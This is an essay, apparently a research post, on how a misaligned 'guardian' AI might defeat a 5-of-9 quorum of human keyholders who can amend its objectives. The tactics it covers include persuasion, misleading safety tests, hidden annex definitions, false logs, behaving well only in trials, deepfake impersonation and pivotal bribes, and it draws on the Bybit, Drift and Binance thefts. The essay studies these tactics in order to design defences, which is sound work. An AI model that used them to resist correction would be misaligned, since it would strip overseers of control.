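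According to the same essay, a modest superiority would be enough. The arithmetic of a quorum supports this, because a moderate advantage in one conversation becomes much larger when the persuader needs five people out of nine. Among Hackenburg's participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. If these were the chances of capturing each keyholder, the AI would defeat a 5-of-9 rule with a probability of 0.45, compared with between 0.04 and 0.16 for human persuaders.

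An older forum post, *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that even this much skill may be unnecessary. Brief contact with an untrusted stranger rarely changes what people do in important matters, and there are evolutionary reasons to expect this. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, mainly because they spend so much time with us. An AI that spent as much time with a person could therefore have a large effect with ordinary skill. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such a system could also influence the person's allies and most of the information they see. People tend not to change their minds when the trusted people around them all believe the same thing.

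Direct evidence on long relationships with AI is thinner. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) reported that over time people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less. They became most attached to systems that showed only moderate eagerness for a relationship. A keyholder who depends on the guardian for company would not necessarily obey it, but might find it harder to vote to restrict it.

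### From a changed opinion to a changed vote

The effect of a 13-point shift depends on how close keyholders are to changing their votes. Suppose each keyholder has a level of support for narrowing the guardian's powers, from 0 to 100, and approves the amendment if her level is above 50. The nine levels are 15, 30, 45, 52, 58, 61, 70, 80 and 90. Six keyholders would approve, one more than the rule requires. If the guardian lowers everyone's support by 13 points, only three still approve and the amendment fails. If all six supporters had started at 70 or higher, the same shift would have changed no votes.

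Winning approval for a change that all nine dislike is much harder. If they all rate it at 10, the guardian has to raise five of their ratings by about 40 points. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the AI moved 7% of people that far when it argued for a conspiracy theory. If the guardian had the same chance with each keyholder, independently of the others, a 5-of-9 rule would fail with a probability of about 0.0002. The true probability may be lower, since the participants in the experiment were unsure at the start. Persuasion at today's level therefore threatens close votes but poses little risk to settled majorities, as long as the guardian has only one conversation with each keyholder.

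The stakes in the experiments were also far lower. Nobody asked a participant to betray a trust, and the largest sacrifice was £1. Tadepalli cites experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI moved voters several times as much as typical political advertising. But a keyholder has more reason than a voter to think carefully, because one keyholder among nine could often decide the outcome, while a single voter hardly ever decides a national election.

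High stakes protect a keyholder mostly against requests that she recognizes as wrong. The guardian can instead argue that her duty is to refuse to narrow its powers, because narrower powers would leave hospitals without protection. A conscientious keyholder may take that argument more seriously than a careless one would. Training her to turn down bribes and report threats would not help much against it.

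Preparation has mixed effects. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Costello and colleagues found that better-educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Frequent users of AI were also harder to persuade, but people who trusted AI were easier to persuade, by a similar amount. A keyholder who has worked with the guardian for years is a frequent user and probably a trusting one. None of these experiments trained participants to resist persuasion, so it is unknown how much such training would help.

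Because the effects decay, a single conversation in spring would matter little by the following winter. But a guardian that advises the keyholders every week could keep the effect near its peak until the vote, if later conversations restore what the first one lost. The effects of several conversations might also add up, or keyholders might grow tired of the same arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated exposure among the questions for future research.

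Signing an approval is a public act, and people seem to be more careful in public. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share of participants willing to post in its favour rose by only about 9 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. A keyholder who has to defend an unusual approval in front of eight colleagues may also hold back, even if the guardian has partly convinced her.

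This caution protects less against blocking, because asking for more time is rarely embarrassing. When the AIs argued against a theory, the share of participants willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and posting shifted against the theories even among people whose private belief had not fallen. Doubt may therefore change public behaviour more easily than belief does. The comparison is imperfect, however, because most of these theories were false and the doubts were justified.

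### Convinced or manipulated

The guardian may talk a keyholder out of supporting the amendment with good reasons or by manipulating her. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a manipulated person who looks back on a decision cannot make sense of her motives and feels "played". A person or an AI told to change someone's opinion will probably use both sound and manipulative arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that the usual experiments do not track how often models use manipulative cues, or whether those cues are what changes people's minds. It is therefore unknown how much of the 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from manipulation.

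A rule that accepted only the votes of keyholders who were rightly convinced could not identify them by results, because the vote comes before the consequences. A sound argument can also lead to a bad outcome. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024) recommends looking at how the persuasion works as well as what it leads to. For a keyholder, that means examining her own experience or the guardian's messages.

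A keyholder's own experience is a poor guide to whether an AI is manipulating her. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, nobody suspected the helpful assistant in the purchase scenarios, so suspicion was a fairly reliable sign of manipulation when it occurred. But at least seven in ten people with a manipulative assistant didn't mention any suspicion. Participants whom Costello's models had argued into a conspiracy theory even rated the AI as more informative than did those whom it had argued out of one.

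The guardian's messages are easier to examine, because the keyholders can record them and check each claim. This would catch lies but not paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements. When GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory, belief in it rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, even in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

Checking claims fails even more clearly when the AI chooses what to investigate. Linch counts this as persuasion too, and economists who study it call it Bayesian persuasion. Suppose a keyholder thinks there is a 30% chance that the amendment is harmful, and will refuse if the chance reaches 50%. Without further evidence she approves. The guardian now designs a safety test that always gives a warning if the amendment is harmful, but also gives one in three sevenths of the cases in which it is harmless. The total chance of a warning is

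0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

and half of that comes from harmful amendments. After a warning, the keyholder correctly concludes that the chance of harm is 50%, and refuses.

With a perfect test, the keyholder would refuse 30% of the time, but with this one she refuses 60% of the time. The guardian has not lied, and she knows exactly how the test works and reasons flawlessly, so fact-checkers would find nothing to correct. If all nine keyholders rely on the same test and share her doubts, it sways them all at once. Whether she has been manipulated depends on how manipulation is defined. She could defend herself by asking for a better test, but only if somebody other than the guardian can run one.

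The most promising way to tell the two kinds of consent apart is to see whether keyholders stand by a decision after hearing a rebuttal. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues found that corrections undid the effect of arguments for a conspiracy theory but preserved the effect of arguments against it. Keyholders could record a provisional vote, hear a critic of the guardian's case, and then vote again. A keyholder who reverses their vote may have been misled, or the critic may have been more persuasive than the guardian.

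Most of the disputed theories in the experiment were plainly false, so the correction could rely on a fact-check. But how much power a guardian should have depends partly on values and on predictions that nobody can check before the vote. The critic would also have to understand the guardian's arguments well enough to find what they leave out. People may need another AI's help to do that, and its advice would need the same scrutiny.

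## Deceiving keyholders about what they approve

If the guardian can mislead keyholders about what a request does, it does not need to change their minds about its powers. Suppose a keyholder wants to narrow those powers and receives a request that appears to do so but actually widens them. If she approves it, the guardian has captured her even though she is honest and still disagrees with it.

Firm views protect a keyholder against persuasion but not against deception about what she is approving. The more she wants to narrow the guardian's powers, the more readily she will approve a request that seems to narrow them. Thieves have similarly tricked groups of people who jointly controlled cryptocurrency into approving requests that did something other than what they believed.

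### Bybit: a transfer that was not a transfer

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept more than 400,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a wallet that needed approval from at least three signers. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved a replacement for the program that controlled the wallet, because it looked to them like a routine transfer within the company. The new program gave thieves control of the wallet, and they took about $1.5 billion.

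*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) traces the deception to the website the signers used to manage the wallet. The thieves had altered the site's code so that when Bybit was about to move money out of this wallet, it sent the signers' devices a different request from the one on the page. The site otherwise worked normally. After a signature, the altered code restored the original details, so the next signer probably saw an ordinary transfer too.

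The signers may also have been shown the request they were really signing. People who control large sums often sign with a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the key and has its own screen. Rivas and colleagues did not know which devices Bybit used, but they reconstructed what some common ones would have displayed. The malicious request had a different destination, a long string of unreadable characters, and a 1 in place of a 0. That digit turned a payment into an instruction to run another program with the full powers of Bybit's wallet. Even a signer who noticed it might have thought it normal, because Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same type in January.

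Bybit's signers had no independent way to check what the request would do. The security company Trail of Bits concludes in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* that they probably relied on a single display and ordinary work computers, though it acknowledges that it inferred this from outside Bybit. It recommends decoding each request with a separate program on a separate machine. Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Bybit Incident*, two days after the theft, and called for validation through several independent channels.

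Rivas and colleagues suggest two further safeguards that don't depend on the signers' attention. Bybit could have used a service that checked every transaction against fixed policies, or a simpler wallet that could only make transfers. With a transfer-only wallet, the signers could still have sent money to the wrong place, but they could not have handed over control of the wallet. Requiring more signatures would probably have helped less, since any additional signers would have used the same website.

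### Drift: approvals given in advance

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, gave control of its settings to a council of five people, any two of whom could act. On 1 April 2026, thieves used the approvals of two members to make themselves administrators. They then took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over roughly 12 minutes.

According to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), the two members signed the transfer of control themselves, in advance, after phishing or misleading requests, and the thieves did not steal their keys. BlockSec, a blockchain security company, wrote this before Drift published a full account and did not describe what the members saw on their screens. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also describes the members as unaware of what they were signing. The thieves had spent months befriending Drift's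 staff under false identities.

An unused approval on Solana normally expires after about 90 seconds. An optional feature, useful for people who sign offline, keeps it valid indefinitely and makes it hard to withdraw, so the thieves could collect approvals and wait for a good moment to use them. On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member, which cancelled the approvals the thieves had collected, but by 30 March they appeared to have two valid ones again. BlockSec suggests that the replacement may even have helped them, because council members expect administrative requests when the council's membership changes.

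Drift also had no time delay between approval and effect. The thieves' first transaction created the proposal to transfer control, and the second carried it out moments later, so the other three members had no chance to object. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) quotes the company's description of "a rapid takeover" of the council's powers. Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours and independently verified information for approvers about what they are authorizing. The two measures work best together, because a delay helps little if nobody reading the pending request can understand it.

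Keyholders who don't sign a request can still help by checking it. Suppose a request needs approval from five of nine keyholders, each of whom independently has a 20% chance of noticing that it is false. If those who notice only refuse to sign, the request still gets five approvals 98% of the time. But if any keyholder can stop it by raising an alarm, and all nine see it before it takes effect, it passes only when nobody notices, which happens 13% of the time (0.8^9). If the AI can show the request to only the five people whose approvals it needs, the chance rises to 33%. With two approvers, as at Drift, it is 64%. These figures don't apply if one false display misleads everyone, as Bybit's website may have done.

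### Binance: no quorum to deceive

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record did not involve a quorum. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reports that the money left the exchange in about 20 minutes on 29 October 2026. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reports no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key.

The thieves took the money from wallets that pay customers automatically. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep such wallets so that customers can withdraw quickly, without a person approving each payment. One of Binance's wallets had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the thieves used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs for these wallets,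 and that Binance's own systems then signed the thieves' transactions.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the thieves used deception to get malicious software onto the computers of Binance engineers. Those engineers were not keyholders, and nobody asked them to approve a payment, so the theft is poor evidence about how well a quorum resists deception. But a quorum whose members approve whatever appears on their screens would act like the signing service, which accepted any request in the right form with the right credentials. No group of people could examine millions of payments, but changes to an AI's objectives should be rare enough for keyholders to examine every one.

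In all three thefts, the most damaging signatures changed who was in control. Bybit's signers replaced the wallet's program, and Drift's council members approved a new administrator. Many of Binance's losses were ordinary payments, but a short signed instruction put its largest Ethereum wallet under the control of the thieves' program, and a single transaction then removed about $2.5 billion. Approving a change to an AI's objectives is similar, because one mistaken approval affects everything the system does afterwards.

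Human attackers carried out all three thefts, although those at Binance also exploited the company's internal AI tool. CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea* reports that an analytics firm blamed the theft on the North Korean unit that the FBI had blamed for the Bybit theft. North Korea denies responsibility for the Binance theft, and Drift attributed its losses to another group linked to the country. These attackers had to gain access from outside, which took five months at Binance, whereas the guardian would not need to.

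### From payments to objectives

A program can work out a payment's amount and destination before anyone signs. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes a standard that lets a signing device turn a row of long numbers into a sentence, such as an offer to swap 0.5 ether for at least 800 digital dollars by a certain date. Even a payment can have a hidden effect, because the same transfer instruction may have a different result if the currency's own program deducts a fee, but somebody can read that program too.

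Some changes to an AI are fairly easy to check. If an amendment removes the guardian's access to hospital networks, an engineer can test whether it can still log in. A change to the guardian's mandate is harder to check. The keyholders can read the new wording, but its effect depends on how the guardian interprets it in situations nobody has described.

A change to the guardian's training is harder still for keyholders to check. The request might contain thousands of example conversations and a rule for scoring the answers, and training would produce a new model made up of billions of numbers. Keyholders can use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, to confirm that the installed model is the one they approved, but not to predict how it will behave. They can test it only in a sample of situations, and the engineers who propose the training may also be wrong about its effects.

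Keyholders would therefore only partly understand many changes, even if nobody wanted to mislead them. At Bybit, someone with the right tool could have found the truth in minutes. For a change in training, there may be no such tool, and the keyholders may turn to the guardian for an explanation because it understands the change best. Its explanation could describe every part of the request accurately and still leave out the consequence that matters.

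### Where a false picture can enter

Keyholders may understand what a request does and still be deceived about the reasons for it. Suppose the guardian asks for permission to stop other systems without waiting for human confirmation, and supports the request with four invented attacks that it claims to have prevented with only seconds to spare. The rest of the request could be completely honest. The Drift thieves deceived software in a similar way. They spent weeks trading a worthless token with themselves to give it a plausible price history, and later used it as collateral. A tool that decodes requests would not expose the invented attacks, because the request does what it appears to do. The keyholders need evidence that the guardian does not control, such as records from the networks it claims to have protected.

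The text of the request can also mislead keyholders. They may read one version and approve another, as at Bybit, or read the right version and miss a detail. Suppose an amendment forbids the guardian from stopping any system "without authorization", but a definition in an annex counts the guardian's own risk assessment as authorization. The amendment then restricts almost nothing. Like the changed digit in Bybit's request, the definition is a small detail that changes what the keyholders are approving. If they work in several languages, each translation can also change the meaning.

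Even when the keyholders are given true facts and a clear text, the predicted effect of the change they approve may be wrong. Suppose they approve new training that should make the guardian more careful about shutdowns, and in trials the retrained model makes far fewer mistakes. If the model can tell a trial from real work, it may be careful only in trials. The trial results would then be accurate but a poor guide to how the model will behave in real work.

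A false record can then keep the keyholders from discovering the deception. Under the amendment with the misleading annex, the guardian's monthly report might list every shutdown as authorized. The keyholders would conclude that the restriction was working and see no reason for another vote. Later requests would also rely on this record, so one false entry could mislead the keyholders several times. They would be safer with a log that the guardian cannot edit and with reports from the owners of the systems it stopped.

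### Displays and decoding tools

An independent display would show keyholders the request on equipment that the guardian cannot alter. Trail of Bits describes a thorough check of this kind for payments. The signer reads the request on her main computer, compares its fingerprint with the one on her signing device, and then decodes the request again on another computer. This takes several minutes, which the company considers unrealistic for ordinary users. Keyholders who vote a few times a year could spare the time, and could spend days on an important change.

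Bybit's signers probably had an independent display, but what it showed was nearly unreadable. BlockSec notes that signing devices often show requests from wallets like Bybit's as a long string of characters, and that support for readable versions is still limited. An isolated screen could show keyholders the full text of an amendment, including its annex, but even a secure one could not show them what new training will do.

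Someone also has to write the readable version. Under the payment standard that Trail of Bits recommends, the developers of each application write the descriptions, and Ledger, which makes signing devices, reviews them for misleading terms. The signer then has to trust the developers and reviewers instead of the website. For changes to an AI's mandate, two separate teams could each build a tool that lists every difference between the current and proposed versions. If the lists differed, the keyholders would stop and find out why.

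Such tools would be good at finding the annex, though a person would still have to realize that it matters. For changes in training, the tools could run the old and new models on the same situations and report where their behaviour differs, but they would miss differences that appear only in situations nobody tried. The teams might also need an AI's help to build tools this complex, and if they used the guardian, it would be helping to describe its own amendment.

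### Plain statements and simpler requests

Keyholders could also require a named person other than the guardian to sign a plain-language statement for every request, which would give that person a reason to read the annex. The statement would cover what the guardian could newly do after the change, what it could no longer do, and what evidence would show that the change had gone wrong.

Engineers could test a statement like this before the vote. People who have seen only the statement would predict what the changed guardian will do in 20 situations, and the engineers would then run it in those situations. If many predictions are wrong, either the statement is misleading or the change does not work as intended. A good score is weaker evidence, because the guardian may behave differently in a trial and, if it suggests the situations, can avoid those in which the statement would fail.

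The proposal for a transfer-only wallet at Bybit suggests a way to reduce how much keyholders need to understand. They could limit ordinary requests to a few kinds of change whose effects they know well, such as removing one of the guardian's permissions or restoring an earlier mandate. A program outside the model could then reject anything else, even if all nine keyholders had approved it. However, the list may omit the correction an AI most needs. A separate procedure for unusual changes would solve that problem, but the guardian could then try to present a dangerous change as an unusual one.

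### Rehearsed refusals

Trail of Bits and Crowell & Moring both recommend tabletop exercises, in which an organization talks through an imagined attack. Keyholders could go further and practise refusing. Organizers would occasionally send them a request whose content does not match its description, and record who noticed. They would need to mix these with genuine requests so that nobody could score well by refusing everything.

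The false part of a practice request has to be harmless, such as a change to an unused setting. Otherwise, keyholders who failed the exercise would have validly approved a dangerous change. Marking the requests as practice would avoid this danger but defeat the purpose. The organizers would have to keep the schedule from both the keyholders and the guardian, or the guardian could wait for a real vote or persuade a suspicious keyholder that a real request was only an exercise.

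Good results in these exercises offer only limited reassurance. A keyholder who misses one false request in four would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time, and among nine such keyholders, the chance that at least one catches all ten is about 41%. The exercises also test only tricks that the organizers can invent, and a superhuman AI may find better ones. They are probably most useful for making refusal feel normal, so that a keyholder who sees a small mismatch is willing to delay eight colleagues.

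### When a failed check blocks a correction

All these defences encourage keyholders to refuse whatever they cannot verify. That rule is sensible for payments, because a company can usually pay the next day instead. But refusing to amend an AI's objectives leaves the old ones in force, so the guardian could block an honest amendment by making it look suspicious. It might introduce a small error into some keyholders' copies so that the fingerprints differ, or write an explanation so complicated that careful people decline to sign.

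Keyholders can make this harder by treating a failed check as a reason to repeat it on other equipment by a fixed date, rather than as a vote against the change. They can also prepare a simple restriction before any dispute arises. If all nine have already studied and tested an amendment that suspends the guardian's power to act without human confirmation, they can approve it while they investigate the complicated change. The guardian could still deceive them about whether the suspension is necessary, but it would find it much harder to deceive them about what the suspension does.

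## Impersonating keyholders and the people they trust

A keyholder may understand a request but be wrong about who sent it or who else supports it. The guardian could exploit this by posing as her colleague, lawyer or adviser to get her to approve or refuse with her own key. It could also pose as a keyholder to the system that tallies approvals, so that a false approval counts towards the threshold. Cryptography is a strong defence against false approvals, but it protects a keyholder from false colleagues only if she insists on using it to verify who they are.

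### What a copied voice cannot sign

Some organizations accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the example of a bank that authorizes transfers by phone, and warns that AI can now fake such a voice. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices were never unique biometric imprints.

A digital signature depends on a private key, not on a face or a voice. Each keyholder's private key stays in her signing device, while anyone can see her public key. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose an amendment has the digital fingerprint 5. The keyholder's device raises 5 to the seventh power and divides by 33, and the remainder, 14, is her signature. To check it, the counting program cubes 14 and divides by 33, and the remainder is 5, which matches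 the fingerprint.

The same signature does not match an amendment with a different fingerprint, so the guardian cannot reuse it. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out the private key from the public one.

### Where people still judge identity

Someone first has to confirm which public key belongs to each keyholder. If the guardian gets its own key recorded under a keyholder's name, every approval it signs with that key will look valid. Initial enrolment is fairly easy to protect, because the nine keyholders can meet once and write down the fingerprints of one another's public keys. When a new member joins later, the others may not know her face or voice well, which would make her easier to impersonate.

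Replacing a lost key is riskier. The keyholder can't sign anything to prove who she is and may be far away, so an official may have to decide on a video call whether the familiar face is really hers. Emergency procedures that let people take part remotely create the same problem and leave less time to solve it.

Suppose two administrators can together replace any keyholder's key, and the AI has a 0.1 chance of fooling each of them, independently. Its chance of fooling both is 0.01, about eleven times its chance of capturing five of nine keyholders if it has the same 0.1 chance with each. It can then replace five keys and approve a change itself. The five real keyholders would notice that their devices had stopped working, but perhaps not in time. If either administrator can act alone, the AI's chance rises to 0.19. Raising the threshold to seven or adding ten more keyholders would not reduce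 these odds.

Recovery is safer if it needs as many approvals as a change to the AI's objectives, and if all keyholders are told about it several days before the new key starts to work. A keyholder who still has her device can then use it to sign an objection. But a keyholder who really has lost her device cannot vote in the meantime. If that leaves eight of nine keyholders active and the threshold is five, the guardian needs four refusals to block a change instead of five.

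Keyholders also need a quick way to suspend a stolen device. If a phone call were enough, the guardian could imitate the voices of five keyholders and suspend their keys. The other four could not form a quorum, so the guardian would block every change without winning over any keyholder. Suspensions that expire after a day or two unless the keyholder confirms them in person would limit this danger.

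### Colleagues who seem to have agreed

In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Dezeen reports that he was suspicious until he joined a video meeting where the other people looked and sounded like his colleagues. He then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. According to Fortune (2024), he discovered the fraud when he checked with head office, and the company began its inquiries a week after the first contact.

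The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reports that, according to police, the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance from video and audio found online, so the false colleagues did not have to answer questions. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by text. Live imitation was also becoming easier. In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says he made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, though it was not very convincing.

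Later frauds impersonated fewer people but took more money. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes how the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message in February 2026 that seemed to come from the head of its parent company and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller using an AI copy of a lawyer's voice then confirmed the request. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, and about €36 million is still missing. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) adds that he knew the real lawyer personally. The same fraudsters were behind both the message and the call, which seemed to come from two separate people. Reuters also mentions a 2025 case in which an imitation of an Italian minister's voice persuaded a businessman to send nearly €1 million,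 which he later got back.

American prosecutors allege a similar scheme on a larger scale. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports the indictment of three people accused of stealing about $129 million. They allegedly used AI to imitate chief executives on phone and video calls, then sent employees to fake lawyers for payment instructions.

In *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, Brinsa quotes from a script that prosecutors say one of the accused used when posing as a lawyer. If an employee asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement, the impostor was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had signed one yet. That answer made it awkward to consult a colleague. At one New York bank, an employee authorized a payment, but the back office stopped it.

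The Arup fraudsters made it appear that colleagues were already involved. The same trick could change a vote among keyholders even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a keyholder thinks there is a 20% chance that an amendment is good, and that each colleague would support a good amendment with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. If four colleagues phone to say they support it, each call multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.7/0.3. Together, the calls multiply the odds by about 30, which raises her estimate from 20% to 88%. But if the guardian impersonated all four colleagues, the calls gave her no evidence about whether the amendment is good.

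The guardian could tell each of the nine keyholders that the other eight had agreed to a change. If five believed it and signed, they would make a quorum, and the record would show five valid signatures. To block a change, the guardian could tell each supporter that five colleagues intended to refuse. Some might think the vote was already lost and not sign.

Keyholders can resist this by ignoring any report of a colleague's opinion unless that colleague has signed it. If they use private threshold signatures, which hide who signed, they will need a separate record of signed opinions that all nine can read. They should also give signing keys to their lawyers and independent experts, because an AI could impersonate these outsiders even if it struggled to impersonate the keyholders to one another. The voice that fooled Fideuram's chairman, for example, belonged to someone outside the bank.

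### How well people spot an imitation

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game in which they decided whether a recording was real or synthetic. Players recognized 71.2% of the synthetic recordings overall, but only 61.3% of those made with commercial software. Compared with a similar study from 2021, accuracy was slightly lower for synthetic recordings, down from 72.9% to 71.2%, and much lower for real ones, down from 72.7% to 64.1%.

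Players in the new study therefore took more than a third of real recordings for fakes. If one call in a hundred were fake and a keyholder judged calls as accurately as the players did, only 2% of the calls she suspected would be fake. In practice she would probably be less suspicious than the players, who were listening for fakes and for whom half the recordings were synthetic. She would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more imitations.

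Detection can be much worse when the recording resembles a real scam. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people each judged 16 clips of scam calls and did worse than chance, partly because they tended to label the clips as human. Those who had been taught about phishing still got an average of 9.6 of the 16 wrong. The sample is small, but *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* also found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses without improving their judgements. In Müller and Choong's game, which showed players the right answer after every round, accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth.

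Keyholders also need to know whether a voice belongs to a particular colleague. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. The imitations in *VIPBench* (2026) were weaker, and 41% of responses attributed the clone to a different speaker. Knowing the person may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who heard a clone of a professor they knew recognized it as a clone only 37% of the time.

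Results for video vary even more. In *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognized 76.0% of real videos but only 52.6% of false ones. They recognized more of the false videos in two comparable collections (74.5% and 69.8%). In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged videos correctly 80.8% of the time overall, though some false videos were much harder to judge than others. Both studies used recorded clips, and the *DF26* volunteers could replay each one up to ten times. On a live call, a keyholder can ask unexpected questions, but she cannot replay the answers and may be thinking about the amendment rather than the caller's face.

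Software can help detect fake voices. The automatic detector in Müller and Choong's study was right 94.5% of the time, but only 83.7% of the time on voices from one newer type of system. Detectors often do poorly on voices from unfamiliar systems, and a superhuman AI could build a new voice system for a single call. Detectors are therefore useful as a warning but not as proof that a caller is genuine.

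### Checking who is speaking

Organizations now use measures against impersonation such as safe words and calls to phone numbers checked in advance, according to ThePrint. Keyholders could also confirm messages in person or with their signing devices.

| Defence | What the guardian may control | Cost when a decision is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting in person | Invitations and travel arrangements | A day or more if keyholders live far apart |
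| Pre-agreed challenge | The call on which they exchange it | Seconds, if they have an unused one |
| Signing device | The computer that delivers the message | Seconds, or days if somebody has lost a device |
| Calling back | The phone network or the stored number | Minutes, or hours if nobody answers |

A pre-agreed challenge works only while the answer is secret. Questions about shared memories are a poor choice, because the guardian has worked with all nine keyholders for years and may know the answers. Random words agreed in person are better, if the keyholders use each word only once. But a guardian that controls both ends of a conversation could ask the real colleague for the answer and pass it on.

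The same trick can defeat a signing device if the device only confirms that a colleague is present. The colleague should therefore sign the exact statement, such as "I support amendment 12". If the guardian changes a word in transit, the signature becomes invalid. This protects the message even on a network the guardian controls, but it does not protect against deception or threats. A thief who has the device and its passcode can also sign in the colleague's name.

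Calling back helps mainly when it uses equipment that the guardian does not run. A second app on the same phone may look like a separate line but offers little protection if the guardian controls the phone. The keyholder also has to call before she signs. The Arup employee's check with head office exposed the fraud, but only after he had sent the money.

Meeting in person is the hardest check for an AI to defeat, since it would need a human impostor who could fool the others. Meeting is also the slowest check, and an AI that wants to avoid a correction benefits from every day of delay. For an urgent vote, signed statements are probably the best choice, with a call over separate equipment if a statement seems out of character.

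The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* treats urgency and secrecy as warning signs, but keyholders who need to restrain a dangerous AI may have good reasons for both. They could decide in advance that signed statements are enough to restrict the guardian's powers temporarily, but that extending those powers requires a meeting. If emergencies relaxed the identity checks for every kind of change, the guardian would have a reason to create an emergency.

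## Bribing a quorum

A keyholder may understand a request, know who sent it, think it is a bad idea and still approve it in return for a reward. Economists who study vote buying have found that the total price of the bribes often rises much more slowly than the number of votes required, so bribing five keyholders may cost much less than five times as much as bribing one. In some cases, a committee costs less to bribe than one of its members would if she decided alone.

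### Three keyholders and three pennies

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) studies an outsider who wants a committee to approve something all its members dislike. Suppose three keyholders control the guardian AI, any two of them can approve a change, and the guardian wants wider powers. If the change passes, each keyholder suffers a loss θ, however she voted. Let θ be 10, meaning that 10 is the smallest payment that would compensate her for the result. Without bribes, all three refuse.

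The guardian now promises each keyholder a penny (0.01) for approving, and another 10 if her approval is pivotal, meaning that the change passes but would have failed without it. Such an offer is called a pivotal bribe. The table shows one keyholder's gain or loss.

| The other two keyholders | She refuses | She approves without a bribe | She approves with a pivotal bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
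| One approves | 0 | −10 | 0.01 |
| Both approve | −10 | −10 | −9.99 |

She is better off taking the bribe and approving, whatever the others do. All three reason this way, so the change passes by three votes to none. Any two approvals would have been enough, so no single keyholder could have changed the outcome by refusing. The guardian owes three pennies and can keep all its promises, while the keyholders have lost 30 between them.

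Each keyholder made her best choice, but the result is worse for all of them, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a keyholder who has promised her colleagues to refuse still gains by approving. Dal Bó shows that the method works for a committee of any size and any threshold short of unanimity, as long as the briber wins at least one more vote than it needs. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the guardian could make offers to six keyholders or to all nine, so a large majority is no evidence that the keyholders really agree.

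The method fails if all three keyholders must approve. Every approval is then pivotal when the change passes, so the guardian has to pay 10 to each keyholder. However, requiring unanimity also lets the guardian block any correction by bribing a single keyholder.

Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture may explain why interest groups seem to pay so little for political favours. He cites American data in which certain groups gained around 10,000 times what they spent. The data fit the model but do little to confirm it, since politicians may have favoured those groups for other reasons.

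### The personal cost of a wrong vote

Few people would betray a public trust for a penny. Dal Bó therefore adds a cost c, which a voter bears for casting the wrong vote even if it changes nothing. It might be guilt or damage to her reputation. The guardian can then pay slightly more than c to all three keyholders, and promise each another θ if she is pivotal. Nobody will be, so this costs about 3c. Or it can buy only two approvals, both of which will be pivotal, at θ + c each. It chooses the cheaper plan:

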